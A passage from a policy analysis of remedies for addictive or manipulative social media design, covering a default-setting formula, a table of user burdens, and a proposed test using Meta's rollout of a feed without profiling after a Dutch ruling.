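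ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to the category of "addictive design". It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe reading a good book. Its objection to the word "addictive" is fair. But a law against keeping people online longer than they want doesn't need a medical diagnosis, and the experiment with phone limits suggests that the problem is common.

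### Noticing, effort or nothing

The remedies ask very different things of the user, which largely determines whom they fail to protect.

| Remedy | What the user has to do | Who remains unprotected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations | Notice when the reasons are bad | People who find them convincing |
| Thinking prompts | Make an effort each time | People who dislike the effort or turn the prompts off |
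| Labels on manipulation | Notice the label and believe it | Users of any system whose tactics nobody can detect |
| Off switches and feeds without profiling | Know about the option, find it and choose it | People who keep the default |
| Safer defaults and changes to the ranking | Nothing | People who turn the feature back on, or whom the new ranking harms |

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that remedies can work without requiring users to do anything. But moving hostile posts down a feed without people noticing is also hidden influence, and somebody has to decide which posts count as hostile. Regulators who favour such remedies should make companies publish what they changed.

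Whether a feature should be off by default depends on how many people would rather not have it. Let *w* be that share, *C* the harm to each of them if they are left with the feature, and *D* the loss to each of the others if they have to go without it. If both groups are equally unlikely to change the setting, off is the better default when

*w* > *D* / (*C* + *D*).

If only 20% of people want to opt out of a feature, as in the survey, having it off by default is better only if the feature harms each of them more than four times as much as its absence harms each of the others. If 58% want it off, off by default is better even when the two harms are equal. The 58% figure is the share of consultation respondents who favoured making addictive features opt-in, counting only those who already supported EU action, so it probably overstates the general public's support.

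However, the two groups are unlikely to behave alike. Someone who misses autoplay will notice the first time a video ends and can turn it back on, while someone who watches more than they meant to may never connect that with a setting. So for features whose absence is obvious, being off by default is better than the formula suggests. The argument is weaker for personalised ranking, because people may not realise why their feed has become dull.

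The Dutch ruling makes it possible to measure how much a better switch changes what people choose. Meta kept about 4% of Facebook and Instagram users on the old interface until at least mid-March 2026 while it fixed bugs, and the rest of the EU still has the old version. Meta could compare the proportions of people with the old and new switches who chose the feed without profiling and who kept it. If those proportions are hardly higher among people with the visible, lasting switch, the difficulty of finding the old one was not the main reason people left the profiled feed on.
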